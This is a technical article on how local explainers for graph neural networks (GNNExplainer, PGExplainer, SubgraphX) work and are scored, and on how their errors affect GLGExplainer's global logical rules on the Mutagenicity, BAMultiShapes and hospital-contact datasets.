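# The reliability of local explanations for graph neural networks, and its effect on global explanations built from them

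## Background: explaining one prediction and explaining a whole graph neural network

A graph neural network (GNN) is a neural network that takes a graph as input. A graph is a set of nodes, some of them joined by edges. Molecules are a common example, with atoms as nodes and chemical bonds as edges. Researchers train GNNs to predict whether a molecule is toxic or can pass from the blood into the brain. The network outputs a class and a probability, but no reason for the prediction. Explainers are methods for finding the part of the graph that the prediction depended on.

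A local explanation explains one prediction on one graph. For a molecule that a GNN classes as mutagenic, meaning liable to cause genetic mutations, it might consist of three atoms and the bonds between them. A global explanation describes how the GNN assigns a class across all graphs, with a rule such as "mutagenic if the molecule contains a nitro group". Some global explainers build their rule from thousands of local explanations, including mistaken ones. The damage these mistakes do depends on how local explainers work and on which mistakes the usual quality scores can detect.

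### How a GNN classifies a molecule

Nitrobenzene is a ring of six carbon atoms with a nitro group (one nitrogen atom bonded to two oxygens) attached. A GNN receives such a molecule as two tables. The adjacency matrix A has a 1 for each pair of bonded atoms and a 0 everywhere else. The feature matrix X has one row per atom, which in the simplest case records only the element. If the columns stand for carbon, nitrogen and oxygen, each carbon starts as (1, 0, 0), the nitrogen as (0, 1, 0) and each oxygen as (0, 0, 1).

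The GNN then updates every atom's vector in several rounds, or layers, by message passing. Ying, Bourgeois and colleagues (2019), in *GNNExplainer*, divide a layer into three steps. For atom i with vector hᵢ and a neighbour j:

- message: mᵢⱼ = MSG(hᵢ, hⱼ, rᵢⱼ), where rᵢⱼ is the type of bond
- aggregation: aᵢ = AGG of all the messages mᵢⱼ from the neighbours of i
- update: new hᵢ = UPDATE(aᵢ, hᵢ)

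Training sets the weights inside these functions, but a version without weights is enough to show the effect. In it, each message is the neighbour's vector, the aggregation sums the messages, and the update adds the atom's own vector to the sum. If we leave out hydrogen atoms, the nitrogen's vector becomes (1, 1, 2) after one layer, which counts one carbon neighbour, the nitrogen itself, and two oxygen neighbours. The vector of the ring carbon next to it becomes (3, 1, 0). After a second layer, that carbon's vector is (10, 2, 2), and the 2 in the last place comes from oxygen atoms that are not bonded to the carbon.

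After L layers, an atom's vector therefore depends on everything within L bonds of it. To classify the whole molecule, the GNN takes the mean, maximum or sum of the atom vectors and passes the result to a small ordinary network that outputs class probabilities (Longa, Azzolin and colleagues, 2024, *Explaining the Explainers in Graph Neural Networks*). By then, information about the nitro group has spread into the vectors of the ring, so nobody can tell which atoms mattered just by looking at the vectors.

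### Explainers for finished models, and models that explain themselves

*A Survey on Explainability of Graph Neural Networks* (Kakkad, Jannu and colleagues, 2023) separates post-hoc explainers from self-interpretable models. A post-hoc explainer works on a trained GNN without changing its weights. A self-interpretable model has one module that selects a subgraph and another that predicts the class from it, and the two are trained together. Self-interpretable models often lose some accuracy, and post-hoc explainers may pick out features that merely correlate with the task.

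XGNN, an early global explainer, generates an artificial graph to which the GNN gives a high score for the chosen class. Ying and colleagues proposed building a global explanation from local ones by aligning the explanations of several instances of a class with that of a reference instance, then taking a median. In *Global Explainability of GNNs via Logic Combination of Learned Concepts* (2022), Azzolin, Longa and colleagues objected that a list of local explanations or a single prototype graph misses any combination of patterns that the GNN has learned, such as "this shape and that one, but not a third". Their GLGExplainer sorts local explanations into concepts, which are groups of similar subgraphs, and fits a logical rule over these concepts.

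### GNNExplainer: a mask for each graph

GNNExplainer, the method of Ying and colleagues, starts from information theory. Let Y be the GNN's prediction and G_S a candidate subgraph. The aim is to maximise the mutual information between them:

MI(Y, G_S) = H(Y) − H(Y | G = G_S)

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. Because the GNN is fixed, H(Y) is constant, so the task is to find a small subgraph on which the GNN's prediction is as certain as possible. Checking every candidate is impractical, since a molecule with 30 bonds has more than a billion subsets of bonds.

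GNNExplainer therefore gives each edge an adjustable number, collected in a mask M. A sigmoid function σ squeezes these numbers into the range from 0 to 1, and the method multiplies the adjacency matrix by the result, entry by entry, so that an edge can be present at strength 0.3. To explain why the GNN predicted class y, it adjusts M by gradient descent to minimise

−log P(y | A ⊙ σ(M), X)

which is small when the GNN still gives class y a high probability on the weakened graph. A penalty on the sum of the mask keeps the explanation small, and an entropy penalty pushes each value towards 0 or 1. The step from whole subgraphs to fractional edges relies on a convexity assumption that neural networks do not satisfy. Ying and colleagues acknowledge this and report that in practice the search often settles on good explanations anyway.

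The main term of this objective rewards a subgraph for preserving the prediction but does not account for the rest of the graph. *On the Probability of Necessity and Sufficiency of Explaining Graph Neural Networks* (2022) therefore describes GNNExplainer as a search for sufficient explanations. The optimisation also starts from scratch for every graph.

### PGExplainer: one network for all graphs

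Luo, Cheng and colleagues (2020), in *Parameterized Explainer for Graph Neural Network*, kept nearly the same objective but replaced the separate masks with one small neural network, which learns to score edges across the whole dataset. For an edge between atoms i and j, it reads the final vectors zᵢ and zⱼ that the GNN has computed for them and returns a score:

ωᵢⱼ = MLP([zᵢ ; zⱼ])

MLP is a multi-layer perceptron, the plainest kind of neural network, and the brackets mean that the two vectors stand end to end. During training PGExplainer turns the scores into random edge strengths:

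êᵢⱼ = σ((log ε − log(1 − ε) + ωᵢⱼ) / τ), with ε drawn uniformly between 0 and 1

A high score makes a strength near 1 likely. The temperature τ controls how close the strengths come to 0 or 1, while keeping the formula smooth enough for gradient descent. The GNN classifies each sampled graph. The loss is the cross-entropy between that output and the GNN's output on the full graph, summed over several samples and all training graphs. PGExplainer adds size and entropy penalties like those of GNNExplainer.

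Once trained, the network scores a new graph in a single pass. Luo and colleagues measured it running up to 108 times as fast as GNNExplainer. Its output is still a local explanation, one weighted subgraph per graph. They also describe their method as giving a global view of the GNN, but "global" there refers to the training. Because the same network scores every graph, its mistakes can repeat across a collection of these subgraphs and need not average out. If it has learned to score carbon–nitrogen bonds too low, for example, it will do so in every molecule where the two atoms have similar vectors.

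### SubgraphX: a search through connected subgraphs

Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2021), in *On Explainability of Graph Neural Networks via Subgraph Explorations*, introduced SubgraphX, which scores whole subgraphs instead of single edges. SubgraphX begins with the full graph and removes one node at a time. If a removal splits the graph, it keeps the largest piece, so every candidate is connected. The possible sequences of removals form a tree, which SubgraphX explores by Monte Carlo tree search. At each step it chooses the removal with the highest sum of its average reward so far and a bonus that shrinks as the search tries that removal more often. A path ends when the subgraph is small enough. After 20 such paths in the published experiments, the best-scoring final subgraph became the explanation.

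The score is a Shapley value, a device from cooperative game theory for dividing a joint gain among players. SubgraphX treats the candidate subgraph as one player and each nearby node as another. It then measures how much the candidate raises the GNN's probability for the predicted class when it joins each possible coalition S of the other players:

φ = Σ over S of [ |S|! (|P| − |S| − 1)! / |P|! ] × [ f(S with the candidate) − f(S) ]

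Here |P| is the number of players. Suppose the candidate is a nitro group and the only other players are two ring carbons. The four coalitions are the empty one, each carbon alone, and both carbons, with weights 1/3, 1/6, 1/6 and 1/3. If adding the nitro group raises the probability by 0.5, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.7 respectively, its Shapley value is 0.6.

The number of coalitions grows exponentially with the number of players, so Yuan and colleagues sample 100 coalitions at random. They also count only nodes within L steps of the candidate as players, where L is the number of GNN layers, because message passing reaches no further. Nodes outside a coalition stay in the graph with their features set to zero, because GNNs react strongly to changes in structure.

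Unlike the objectives of GNNExplainer and PGExplainer, the Shapley score compares predictions with and without the candidate. SubgraphX requires its explanations to be connected, which is a drawback when the evidence lies in two places. If a molecule has nitro groups at opposite ends, a connected explanation must either omit one or include the chain of atoms between them. PGExplainer can return several separate pieces, and Azzolin and colleagues gave this as a reason for choosing it.

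Running time also matters when a global explainer needs a subgraph from every graph. On molecules averaging 25 atoms, Yuan and colleagues timed SubgraphX at 77.8 seconds per graph and GNNExplainer at 16.2 seconds. PGExplainer took 0.02 seconds per graph after 362 seconds of training. At those rates, explaining a dataset of 4,337 molecules would take almost four days with SubgraphX, about 20 hours with GNNExplainer and under eight minutes with PGExplainer, including training.

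### From edge weights to a subgraph

GNNExplainer and PGExplainer produce a soft mask, which gives each edge a weight between 0 and 1. A subgraph is a hard mask, which either includes or excludes each edge. Converting the soft mask into a hard one is a separate decision that can change the explanation a good deal.

An explainer might give the bonds of nitrobenzene these weights: 0.94 and 0.91 for the two nitrogen–oxygen bonds, 0.52 for the carbon–nitrogen bond, 0.47 and 0.45 for two ring bonds, and 0.12 or less for the other four ring bonds. A threshold of 0.5 keeps the nitro group and the bond that joins it to the ring. A threshold of 0.6 drops that bond. A top-k cut keeps the k heaviest edges, so with k = 5 it keeps all three of these bonds and the two heaviest ring bonds.

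Published experiments often use the known correct explanation to choose k. Luo and colleagues drew the top k edges, setting k to the number of edges in the known motif (a small recurring subgraph, such as a nitro group in a molecule) for synthetic graphs and to 10 for molecules. This is reasonable for drawing a graph that contains the motif. On a graph without it, selecting the top k edges still returns k edges, and a global explainer would have to treat them as evidence like any others.

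Azzolin and colleagues faced this problem because they needed subgraphs from graphs of both classes. For molecules, they chose the threshold with the best F1 score over all graphs, including those without the motif. F1 combines the share of selected edges that belong to the motif with the share of motif edges that are selected. For datasets where they did not want to use the known motifs, they sorted each graph's weights from high to low and set the threshold at the first weight at least 40% lower than the previous one. On the nitrobenzene weights, this rule puts the threshold at the carbon–nitrogen bond, where the weight falls by 43%. After the cut, each connected piece counts as a separate local explanation. Azzolin and colleagues regard the choice of threshold as a fundamental problem that the field tends to neglect.

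Thresholding a soft mask can also remove qualities that the mask had. *On the Probability of Necessity and Sufficiency of Explaining Graph Neural Networks* reports separate scores for soft and thresholded explanations, and suggests that thresholding made one of its necessity scores extremely low.

### Sufficiency and necessity

Researchers can test an explanation subgraph by giving the GNN either the subgraph alone or the graph with the subgraph removed. *Learning and Evaluating Graph Neural Network Explanations* (2022) defines a percentage for each test. The probability of sufficiency (PS) is the percentage of graphs for which the GNN's prediction stays the same when it is given only the explanation. The probability of necessity (PN) is the percentage for which the prediction changes when the explanation is removed.

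The more common scores are Fidelity+ and Fidelity−, for which the survey *Explainability in Graph Neural Networks* (2020) gives the standard definitions. Write f(G) for the probability that the GNN gives to its original predicted class. Averaged over all graphs,

Fidelity+ = f(G) − f(G without the explanation)

Fidelity− = f(G) − f(explanation alone)

A high Fidelity+ indicates necessity and a low Fidelity− indicates sufficiency. The survey also defines versions that count changed predictions instead of measuring changes in probability. If the reference is the GNN's original prediction, the counting version of Fidelity+ equals PN and that of Fidelity− equals 1 − PS.

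An explanation can do well on one score and badly on the other. Suppose a GNN gives a molecule with two nitro groups a probability of 0.95 of being mutagenic, and either group is enough to convince it:

| Explanation | f(explanation alone) | f(rest of the molecule) | Fidelity+ | Fidelity− |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One nitro group | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| Both nitro groups | 0.96 | 0.20 | 0.75 | −0.01 |
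| The carbon ring | 0.20 | 0.96 | −0.01 | 0.75 |

One nitro group is sufficient for the prediction but not necessary, because the GNN can make the same prediction from the other. The negative values are valid and mean that the GNN became slightly more confident when some other part of the molecule was removed.

Several papers combine the two scores into one number. *A Survey of Explainable Graph Neural Networks* (2022) describes the characterization score as the harmonic mean of Fidelity+ and 1 − Fidelity−, which is low whenever either part is low. Longa and colleagues use a similar average, but they first average each part over several thresholds between 0 and 1, so their result does not depend on a single threshold.

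The size of an explanation distorts all of these scores, since removing half a molecule will change most predictions regardless of what that half contains. Researchers therefore usually compare explainers at equal sparsity, meaning that their explanations leave out the same share of the graph. Recent work still does this, including *A Polynomial Architecture-Attribution Co-Design Framework for Exact Aumann-Shapley Attribution in GNNs* (2026).

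A harder problem is that the test graphs, such as a nitro group without a ring or a ring with a piece removed, resemble nothing in the training data. The GNN's output may reflect this unfamiliarity as much as the missing evidence. The 2026 framework therefore treats its scores as comparisons between methods under one shared procedure. *AIMing for Standardised Explainability Evaluation in GNNs* (2026) changes the test itself. It measures sufficiency by sampling many larger subgraphs that contain the explanation and counting how often the predicted class stays the same. It measures necessity by sampling subgraphs that do not contain the whole explanation and counting how often the class changes. These samples are closer to real graphs than a bare fragment is, which reduces the problem but does not remove it.

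### Plausibility

Sufficiency and necessity concern faithfulness, which is how well an explanation shows what the GNN uses. Plausibility is how well the explanation matches what people regard as the right reason. Measuring plausibility requires a known answer, such as a motif planted in a synthetic graph. Ying and colleagues introduced the usual set-up, which labels the motif's edges as positive and all other edges as negative, and treats the explainer's weights as predictions of those labels.

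The usual score is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which many papers shorten to AUC. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen motif edge has a higher weight than a randomly chosen edge outside the motif, with ties counting as half. A perfect ranking scores 1 and random weights score about 0.5.

AUROC depends only on the order of the weights, so it does not determine where to cut. In the nitrobenzene example, both nitrogen–oxygen bonds have higher weights than the other seven bonds. If those two bonds are the motif, the AUROC is the maximum of 1, but the cuts tried above returned subgraphs of two, three and five bonds. The input to a global explainer that works with hard subgraphs therefore depends on the cut. Published figures can also leave out cases that are hard to score. Luo and colleagues computed AUC only on mutagenic molecules because the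 others have no agreed motif.

Plausibility is evidence about the GNN only if the GNN has learned to use the planted motif. Longa and colleagues tried to ensure this by discarding every GNN with a training accuracy below 95% and explaining only correctly classified graphs. This makes it more likely that the GNN uses the motif, but a GNN can also classify a graph correctly without it, and a faithful explanation would then get a low plausibility score.

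### Rule fidelity

Global explanations have their own score, called rule fidelity. For a rule R that assigns a class to each graph, rule fidelity is the share of graphs on which R and the GNN give the same class. Azzolin and colleagues measure it as the accuracy with which GLGExplainer's final logic network matches the GNN's predictions. They separately report how often the extracted formulas match the true labels. The two measures can differ, because a rule that copies a GNN perfectly, including its errors, has a rule fidelity of 1 but is only as accurate as the GNN.

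Rule fidelity compares the rule's class labels with the GNN's, without removing edges or testing any single subgraph. A high value is easier to reach when the classes are uneven, since a rule that always predicts the same class has a rule fidelity of 0.8 if the GNN assigns that class to 80% of the graphs.

Papers use the word "fidelity" without a qualifier for quite different measures. Yuan and colleagues use it for the fall in the prediction when the explanation is removed, which is Fidelity+. Kakkad and colleagues use it for the loss of accuracy when only the explanation remains, measured against the true labels rather than the GNN's own predictions. Azzolin and colleagues use it for rule fidelity. The meanings of the plus and minus signs also vary. *Quantifying Explanation Quality in Graph Neural Networks using Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2026) reverses the usual convention in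 its formulas, attaching the plus sign to the graph that keeps the important part and the minus sign to the graph that loses it.

### Mutagenicity and BAMultiShapes

Two datasets recur in work on global explanations. One, Mutagenicity, contains 4,337 molecules, averaging about 30 atoms, each labeled by whether it causes mutations in the bacterium *Salmonella typhimurium*. Chemists associate mutagenicity with nitro groups (NO₂) and, as Azzolin and colleagues note, with fused rings, since molecules with at least three fused rings are mutagenic more often than those with fewer. Luo and colleagues took NO₂ and the amino group NH₂ as the motifs of the mutagenic class and treated carbon rings as background because rings occur in both classes. These motifs are an informed guess about what a GNN should learn, and the non-mutagenic class has no motifs.

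Both Ying and colleagues and Luo and colleagues call this dataset MUTAG. Yuan and colleagues tested SubgraphX on a different dataset with the same name, which contains 188 smaller molecules, so results from the two datasets are not comparable.

Azzolin and colleagues built BAMultiShapes to test whether a global explainer can recover a rule that combines several patterns. It consists of 1,000 Barabási–Albert graphs, random networks in which new nodes tend to attach to nodes that already have many connections. Most also contain one or more planted shapes: a house (a square with a triangular roof), a grid, or a wheel. Graphs with exactly two of the three shapes belong to class 1, and those with none, one or all three belong to class 0. *Model-Level GNN Explanations via Rule-to-Graph Readout for Logit Reconstruction* (2025) selects the dataset for detailed rule analysis because one can verify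 both the true labelling logic and the GNN's behaviour, which is rarely possible.

No single shape determines the class, since a house appears in graphs of both class 0 and class 1. If a local explainer finds the house in a class 1 graph but misses the grid, it has returned a correct part of the explanation, even though a house alone indicates class 0. A plain random graph is also difficult to explain, because it is in class 0 for lack of a second shape and a subgraph can only show what is present. An explainer that must return some edges for such a graph will return background, which a global explainer then has to use.

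## GLGExplainer: a logical rule built from PGExplainer's subgraphs

GLGExplainer turns the subgraphs that PGExplainer extracts from a whole dataset into one logical formula for each class. Azzolin and colleagues built it from three trainable parts. A second GNN converts each subgraph into a vector, a set of reference vectors sorts the subgraphs into concepts, and a small logic network predicts the original GNN's output from the concepts present in a graph. These parts are trained together, while the original GNN and PGExplainer stay fixed. If PGExplainer misses a motif, no later step searches the original graph for it.

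### From edge weights to separate pieces

GLGExplainer receives local explanations as the connected pieces left after the threshold removes low-weight edges. For example, if a molecule is a benzene ring with two nitro groups, the threshold might leave both nitro groups and one stray carbon–carbon bond. GLGExplainer then receives only these three pieces. It does not receive the edge weights, so a piece that barely passed the threshold counts as much as one with weights near 1. It also does not receive the pieces' positions in the molecule, so the rule cannot depend on how far apart the nitro groups are.

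### From pieces to concepts

The second GNN, h, maps each piece to a vector e of ten numbers. It uses the node features of the original dataset, so in a molecule it can distinguish a nitro group from a pair of carbons by their elements. In BAMultiShapes every node has the same features, so h can distinguish a house from a wheel only by how the nodes connect.

GLGExplainer compares e with m other vectors of the same length, the prototypes p₁ to p_m. They start at random values and move during training, and each one defines a concept. The following function measures how strongly a piece belongs to concept i:

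d(pᵢ, e) = softmax( log[(‖e − p₁‖² + 1) / (‖e − p₁‖² + ε)], …, log[(‖e − p_m‖² + 1) / (‖e − p_m‖² + ε)] )ᵢ

Here ‖e − p₁‖² is the squared distance between the two vectors, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Azzolin and colleagues call d a distance function, although it is large when the piece is close to the prototype. The softmax turns the m numbers into positive shares that sum to 1. Since it undoes the logarithms, each prototype's share is its ratio divided by the sum of all the ratios.

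Suppose there are two prototypes, one for NO₂ and one for everything else, and a nitro group's vector lies at squared distances of 0.1 and 4 from them. The ratios are about 11 and 1.25, which give shares of 0.90 and 0.10. The vector of the stray carbon–carbon bond might lie far from both prototypes, at squared distances of 19 and 9. Its ratios would then be 1.05 and 1.11, and its shares 0.49 and 0.51.

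GLGExplainer next rounds the largest share to 1 and the others to 0. Each nitro group becomes (1, 0) and the stray bond becomes (0, 1), even though its two shares were almost equal. GLGExplainer matches a subgraph to the nearest prototype even if it resembles none of them, so every mistaken subgraph is assigned to some concept.

Rounding blocks gradient descent, because a small change in a share usually leaves the rounded value unchanged. GLGExplainer therefore uses the rounded values to make predictions and the unrounded ones to compute gradients. This is called the straight-through trick. When Azzolin and colleagues turned off the rounding, the logic network still matched the GNN well, but the fidelity of the extracted formulas fell by more than half. They conjecture that the network was using a piece's exact position among the prototypes, which a formula over concepts cannot express.

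### From concepts to a formula

A graph usually yields several pieces, and max-pooling merges their vectors by keeping the largest value in each position. For the molecule with two nitro groups, (1, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1) become (1, 1). This concept vector records which concepts occur but not how often, so a molecule with one nitro group and the same stray bond would have an identical vector.

The logic network, an entropy-based logic explained network (E-LEN), is a small neural network that predicts a class from the concept vector. Its training target is the GNN's prediction, not the true label. To obtain a formula, GLGExplainer lists the concept vectors that occur and the class that the network gives to each. In the published Mutagenicity run there were two concepts, so the list is short:

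| NO₂ | Others | Class |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | mutagenic |
| 1 | 1 | mutagenic |
| 0 | 1 | not mutagenic |

Each row becomes a clause that joins the concepts with AND, negating those that are absent. The rule for a class joins its clauses with OR. For the mutagenic class, the rule is "(NO₂ and not Others) or (NO₂ and Others)", which simplifies to "NO₂".

The published formulas omit negated concepts for readability, but the negations still apply. A clause that lists only "house" therefore means that PGExplainer returned a house and no other kind of subgraph, though the graph may contain others. On BAMultiShapes, the formula for class 0 has five clauses of one concept each, while most clauses for class 1 combine two concepts. If a class 1 graph contains a house and a grid but PGExplainer returns only the house, the graph gets the same concept vector as a graph with only a house, and the rule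 places it in class 0.

In a talk on the method, Azzolin and colleagues described local explanations as often noisy and global explainers as a way to abstract from them. The Mutagenicity rule can ignore surplus pieces, since an extra carbon bond next to a nitro group leaves the class unchanged, but it cannot correct for missing ones. If PGExplainer leaves out a molecule's only nitro group, the molecule has the same concept vector as one without a nitro group.

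### The three-part loss

The embedding network, the prototypes and the logic network all learn by minimising one loss:

L = L_surr + λ₁ L_R1 + λ₂ L_R2

L_surr, the surrogate loss, measures disagreement with the GNN. If y is the class that the GNN predicts, 0 or 1, and q is the probability that the logic network gives to class 1, then for each graph

L_surr = −y (1 − q)^γ log q − (1 − y) q^γ log(1 − q)

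This is a focal loss, which is cross-entropy with an extra factor that reduces the weight of easy cases. Azzolin and colleagues set γ to 2. If the GNN predicts class 1 and the logic network gives that class a probability of 0.9, the factor is 0.01. At a probability of 0.3 the factor is 0.49, so training concentrates on the graphs the logic network gets wrong.

The other two terms keep the prototypes near the data. With D as the set of all local explanations,

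L_R1 = (1/m) Σ over prototypes pⱼ of [ the smallest ‖pⱼ − h(piece)‖² over all pieces in D ]

L_R2 = (1/|D|) Σ over pieces in D of [ the smallest ‖pⱼ − h(piece)‖² over all prototypes ]

L_R1 pulls every prototype towards at least one piece, which keeps prototypes out of empty regions. L_R2 pulls every piece towards at least one prototype. Azzolin and colleagues chose λ₁ = 0.09 and λ₂ = 0.00099 by cross-validation and used these values for all datasets.

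No term in the training loss favours grouping subgraphs of the same shape into one concept. GLGExplainer groups similar subgraphs only because this helps the logic network copy the GNN, and it can group dissimilar ones for the same reason. On BAMultiShapes, one concept collected the subgraphs that contained any two different shapes. In an earlier extended abstract of the work, Azzolin and colleagues explain that two shapes occur together only in class 1, so a single concept for all such pairs is enough to predict the class. A concept in GLGExplainer is thus a group of subgraphs that are interchangeable for predicting the GNN's output, even if they don't look alike.

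### The original results

Azzolin and colleagues tested GLGExplainer on BAMultiShapes, on Mutagenicity and on their own dataset, the Hospital Interaction Network. The hospital data come from wearable sensors that recorded face-to-face contacts in a geriatric ward in Lyon over four days in December 2010. The team divided the recordings into five-minute snapshots and extracted the network of people up to three contacts away from each doctor and nurse. Everyone in the network except the person at the centre is labelled as a doctor, nurse, patient or administrator, and the GNN has to predict whether the person at the centre is a doctor or a nurse. With the classes balanced, the dataset contains 1,760 graphs.

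The table shows results on the test set. Rule fidelity and rule accuracy are averages over five runs with different random seeds, and concept purity is the average over the concepts from the best run.

| Dataset | Concepts | GNN accuracy | Rule fidelity | Rule accuracy | Concept purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BAMultiShapes | 6 | 0.99 | 0.96 ± 0.03 | 0.96 ± 0.03 | 0.87 ± 0.24 |
| Mutagenicity | 2 | 0.86 | 0.81 ± 0.01 | 0.79 ± 0.01 | 1.00 ± 0.00 |
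| Hospital Interaction Network | 4 | 0.86 | 0.85 ± 0.02 | 0.85 ± 0.02 | 0.78 ± 0.18 |

These are the team's own figures, and later attempts to reproduce them gave much lower values. For example, *GRAPHTRAIL* (Armgaan, Dalmia and colleagues, 2024) reports a rule fidelity of 0.48 on BAMultiShapes and 0.62 on Mutagenicity.

The Mutagenicity rule amounts to "mutagenic if PGExplainer returns a nitro group", and it disagrees with the GNN on about one molecule in five. Azzolin and colleagues point out that fused rings are also associated with mutagenicity, but neither of the two concepts represents rings. The rule for the hospital data matches the common belief that nurses mostly meet other nurses and patients, while doctors more often meet other doctors. This match shows that the rule is plausible, but nobody knows the correct explanation for that dataset, so the only evidence that the rule describes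 the GNN is its fidelity of 0.85.

The figures also depend on which graphs are included. In their extended abstract, Azzolin and colleagues discarded every graph that the GNN misclassified and reported 0.99 on BAMultiShapes and 0.85 on Mutagenicity. In the conference paper, they kept those graphs and reported 0.96 and 0.81. A user who wants to find a GNN's mistakes needs the conference paper's figures.

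### Concept purity

Concept purity measures whether the pieces in a concept are of the same kind. Azzolin and colleagues labelled every piece with the known motif that it matched, or with "Others" if it matched none. The purity of a concept C is then

purity(C) = (number of pieces in C with the most common label) / (number of pieces in C)

A concept with 90 houses and 10 grids has a purity of 0.9. The reported score is the unweighted mean across concepts, so a concept with 20 members counts as much as one with 2,000. The large spread in purity on BAMultiShapes comes from the mixed concept, which contains various pairs of shapes.

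The perfect purity score on Mutagenicity is easier to reach than it looks. One of the two concepts contains nitro groups, and the other contains fragments labelled "Others". That label covers every fragment that is not a known motif, so a concept full of unrelated fragments can have a purity of 1. For the hospital data, which have no known motifs, the labels were the seven most frequent combinations of people, with "Others" for the rest. This labelling can lower purity, since two nearly identical contact patterns may have different labels.

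A rule can agree with the GNN on more than nine graphs in ten even when its symbols stand for groups of subgraphs too mixed for any single picture to represent. When Azzolin and colleagues gave GLGExplainer only two concepts on BAMultiShapes, purity on the validation set was 0.42, yet rule fidelity was 0.93. With eight concepts, purity rose to 0.91 and fidelity only to 0.95. Purity also covers only the subgraphs that PGExplainer returned, so a motif that it missed in every graph would not lower the score.

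### A GNN error that appeared in the rule

The best evidence that GLGExplainer describes the GNN rather than the true labels is that its formula reproduces one of the GNN's errors. In BAMultiShapes, graphs with a house, a grid and a wheel belong to class 0, but the GNN misclassified every such graph in the training set. GLGExplainer's formula also assigns the combination of all three shapes to class 1.

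On the training sets of all three datasets, the rules matched the GNN more often than they matched the labels: 0.96 versus 0.92 on BAMultiShapes, 0.82 versus 0.78 on Mutagenicity, and 0.89 versus 0.86 on the hospital data. Some gap is expected because the logic network trains on the GNN's predictions. But the network could reproduce the GNN's error on three-shape graphs only because PGExplainer's subgraphs distinguished those graphs from the rest of class 0.

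Based on this case, the abstract of the conference paper calls GLGExplainer "a promising diagnostic tool". However, the three-shape graphs are rare and none occurs in the test set, so the test fidelity of 0.96 doesn't cover them. The team could also confirm the error without GLGExplainer, by tabulating the GNN's accuracy for each combination of planted shapes. Nobody can make such a table for a molecular dataset whose relevant patterns are unknown, which is where a diagnostic tool would be most useful. In such a dataset, a surprising clause could come from an error by either the GNN or PGExplainer.

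The extended abstract gave weaker evidence for the same point. Its formula for class 0 lacked the three-shape combination, which Azzolin and colleagues took as a sign that GLGExplainer was explaining the GNN rather than the dataset. But they had already discarded all misclassified graphs, which removed every three-shape graph from the training data, so the combination would have been missing however the GNN handled it. The conference paper keeps these graphs, and its formula contains a clause that depends on how the GNN classifies them.

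### Where human choices enter

Azzolin and colleagues present their formulas as being in the input domain and requiring no prior knowledge. On Mutagenicity, however, they chose the threshold by its F1 score, which requires someone to mark beforehand which bonds belong to a known motif. This choice adjusted the local explanations towards the expected answer before GLGExplainer processed them. The appearance of NO₂ in the rule is therefore weak evidence that the method can find the nitro group without prior knowledge. The adjustment does not guarantee a high rule fidelity, because the GNN's predictions do not depend on the threshold.

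For BAMultiShapes and the hospital data, GLGExplainer uses the 40% drop rule, which doesn't require motifs. But the 40% is a choice, and the rule works well only if the weights drop sharply somewhere. Suppose a graph has nine edges with weights of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and so on down to 0.1. The drops between neighbouring weights grow from 11% to 33%, then reach 50% between the last two edges, so the explanation keeps eight of the nine edges.

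Known motifs also influenced the number of concepts. The team chose the smallest number that gave satisfactory fidelity and purity on a validation set, and purity on BAMultiShapes and Mutagenicity depends on the motif labels. For BAMultiShapes, they chose six concepts. Two would have given almost the same fidelity, but their purity of 0.42 indicates that they would have been unreadable.

The team had to adjust PGExplainer. On BAMultiShapes they changed its settings and turned off the entropy penalty, which normally pushes the edge weights towards 0 or 1. On the hospital data they removed every piece that did not include the person whose job the GNN had to predict. For a three-class version of BAMultiShapes, described in the extended abstract, they doubled the size of PGExplainer's hidden layer because the local explanations were otherwise very poor. Judging this requires some idea of what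 a good explanation looks like, which researchers have for planted shapes but often lack for real data.

The last choice comes after training, when a person has to inspect the members of each concept and name the symbol that stands for it in the formula, such as P₀ or P₁. In this step, the GLGExplainer team rewrote the mixed BAMultiShapes concept as a conjunction of the shapes it contained. The 2025 version of *LogicXGNN*, a paper on a rival global explainer, reports that GLGExplainer's public code included precomputed PGExplainer explanations but not the code that had produced them, so the LogicXGNN team had to tune PGExplainer themselves. They also used concepts from their own method to provide the domain knowledge that GLGExplainer needed.

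### What "faithful to the data domain" means

Azzolin and colleagues describe GLGExplainer as inherently faithful to the data domain, in contrast to XGNN, which generates new graphs and needs domain-specific rules to keep them valid. A generated graph may score highly with the GNN and still resemble nothing in the dataset. GLGExplainer avoids this problem because its subgraphs are cut from real graphs. In their tests, XGNN also could not generate any graph that the GNN assigned to class 0 of BAMultiShapes with a confidence of at least 0.5.

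An explanation can be faithful to the data domain without showing what the GNN uses, because this property only requires that the subgraphs come from real graphs. If PGExplainer returned a carbon ring from every molecule and the GNN ignored rings, the explanation would still meet this requirement, because each ring would be part of a real molecule.

A formula in GLGExplainer tests for concepts, each of which is a point in a ten-dimensional space together with all the subgraphs that lie closest to it. The reader sees only one representative subgraph per concept. As Armgaan and colleagues point out, applying the formula to a new molecule requires running the local explainer, embedding its subgraphs and assigning each to its nearest concept. The fidelity of 0.81 on Mutagenicity measures how well this whole procedure matches the GNN's predictions, not how well a search for NO₂ in each molecule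 would match them. In the final version of *LogicXGNN*, Geng, Zhao and colleagues (2026) criticise existing rule-based explainers in general for measuring fidelity on such abstract concepts instead of on the subgraphs that users see.

### The stated limitation and the proxy proposal

In their conclusion, Azzolin and colleagues write that GLGExplainer's fidelity depends directly on the local explanations' "representativeness and discriminability with respect to the task-specific class". They do not formally define either term. Representativeness is best understood as how completely the local explanations cover the patterns the GNN uses across the dataset, and class-discriminability as how well one can infer the GNN's predicted class from a local explanation alone.

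Local explanations can be representative without indicating the class, or the reverse. If an explainer returned one carbon ring from every molecule, all the molecules would have the same concept vector. The logic network would then have to predict the same class every time, however well the rings represented the dataset. Azzolin and colleagues describe this case, noting that the logic network cannot copy the GNN if the concept vectors show no class-specific pattern. If an explainer instead found every nitro group but no fused rings, its subgraphs would clearly indicate the class where they occur. They would still not be representative if the GNN also relied on fused rings, and the resulting formula could not include those rings. Such omissions can limit the rule's fidelity in a way that further training of the logic network cannot fix.

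The same passage suggests that, because poor local explanations reduce rule fidelity, researchers might use rule fidelity as a proxy for the quality of local explanations, which is notoriously difficult to assess. Measuring rule fidelity requires neither known motifs nor running the GNN on unnatural fragments. Fidelity is a better candidate than formula accuracy, which the extended abstract by Azzolin and colleagues had suggested, because accuracy also falls when the GNN is wrong. Both versions leave investigating this idea to future work.

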